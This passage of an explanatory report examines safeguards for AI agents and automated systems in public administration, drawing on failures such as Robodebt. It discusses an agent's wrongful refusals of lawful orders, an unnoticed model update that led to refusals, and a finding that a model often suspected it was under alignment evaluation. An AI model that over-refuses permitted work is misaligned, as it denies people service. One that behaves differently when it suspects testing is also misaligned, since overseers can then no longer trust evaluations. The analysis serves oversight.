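An AI agent designed to refuse unlawful orders would also refuse many lawful ones by mistake. Suppose officials give an agent 100,000 orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful. It refuses 90 of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 2% of the lawful ones, or 1,998. About 96% of its refusals are then mistakes. Officials would soon learn to override it without much thought, unless it refused only clear violations and referred unclear cases to a court or an independent legal officer.

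Blycha and colleagues place the check outside the model instead. Under their proposal, the machine-readable instrument that limits an agent's authority could include the statutes and court rulings that apply to each act at the time. An outside check is easier to inspect and update than a model's training, and one model's odd reading of a statute would matter less. But the same question arises when somebody has to turn the statutes into clauses that software can apply. This is easy for a payment limit, but a standard such as "fair and reasonable" requires deciding the hard cases in advance or leaving them to another model.

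Neither approach would have applied directly to Robodebt or Arkansas, because both systems used simple formulas, which have no capacity to assess whether they are lawful. But an AI agent helping to draft the Robodebt proposal for cabinet might have noticed that the proposal no longer mentioned new legislation.

### What tests before use can miss

Even a perfect test record can't rule out rare errors. If a system makes no mistakes in n representative tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 tests without a mistake, it might therefore still get one case in 1,000 wrong, which would mean 1,000 wrong decisions a year in a programme that makes a million.

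The tests also have to resemble real use. Amsterdam's corrected model looked good on old cases but did worse on new applicants. Agencies that buy a language model because of its scores on general tests face the same problem, as New York's chatbot for business owners showed.

Language models add a newer difficulty because they can recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary work if the model may have known it was being tested, although the finding does not show that this model behaved better because of its suspicion.

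The problem matters most for agents that can act on their own, and hardly at all for a program that divides wages by 26. Colorado's officials may also have worked more carefully because they were in a trial, and the remedy is similar in both cases. An agency can run the model on real files alongside its staff without using the output in decisions, then keep checking random cases after launch without marking them as checks. It will still have trouble catching a model that misbehaves only rarely.

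### Matching safeguards to failures

The table gives the safeguard that would most probably have prevented each failure, and whether a human reviewer alone would have been enough.

| Failure | Safeguard most likely to stop it | Would a human reviewer have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaged debts | Independent legal advice before launch; suspension after repeated tribunal defeats | No. Officers had to apply the same rule |
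| Wrong care hours in Arkansas | Comparing the software with hand calculations before launch | Only with power to change the hours |
| Backlog after the Arkansas ruling | A working fallback | No |
| Michigan's fraud findings | Proof of intent before any finding; no collection during an appeal | No. Investigators used the same averaged wages |
| Bias in Amsterdam's model | A live trial with repeated bias tests, which did stop it | Doubtful. Caseworkers had biases of their own |
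| Misread veterans' contracts | Checking values against the public database; giving the model the whole contract | Yes, with hours per contract instead of minutes |
| Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT | Requiring approval from the official with legal authority | No. The reviewers wanted the cancellations |
| New York's wrong business advice | Testing on the city's own rules | Not practical for a public chatbot |
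| A provider's unnoticed model update | A fixed version, with new tests before any change | Unlikely. Each refusal could look reasonable |
| Alleged threats against bidders in Albania | A criminal investigation | Only if the reviewer asked why bidders withdrew |
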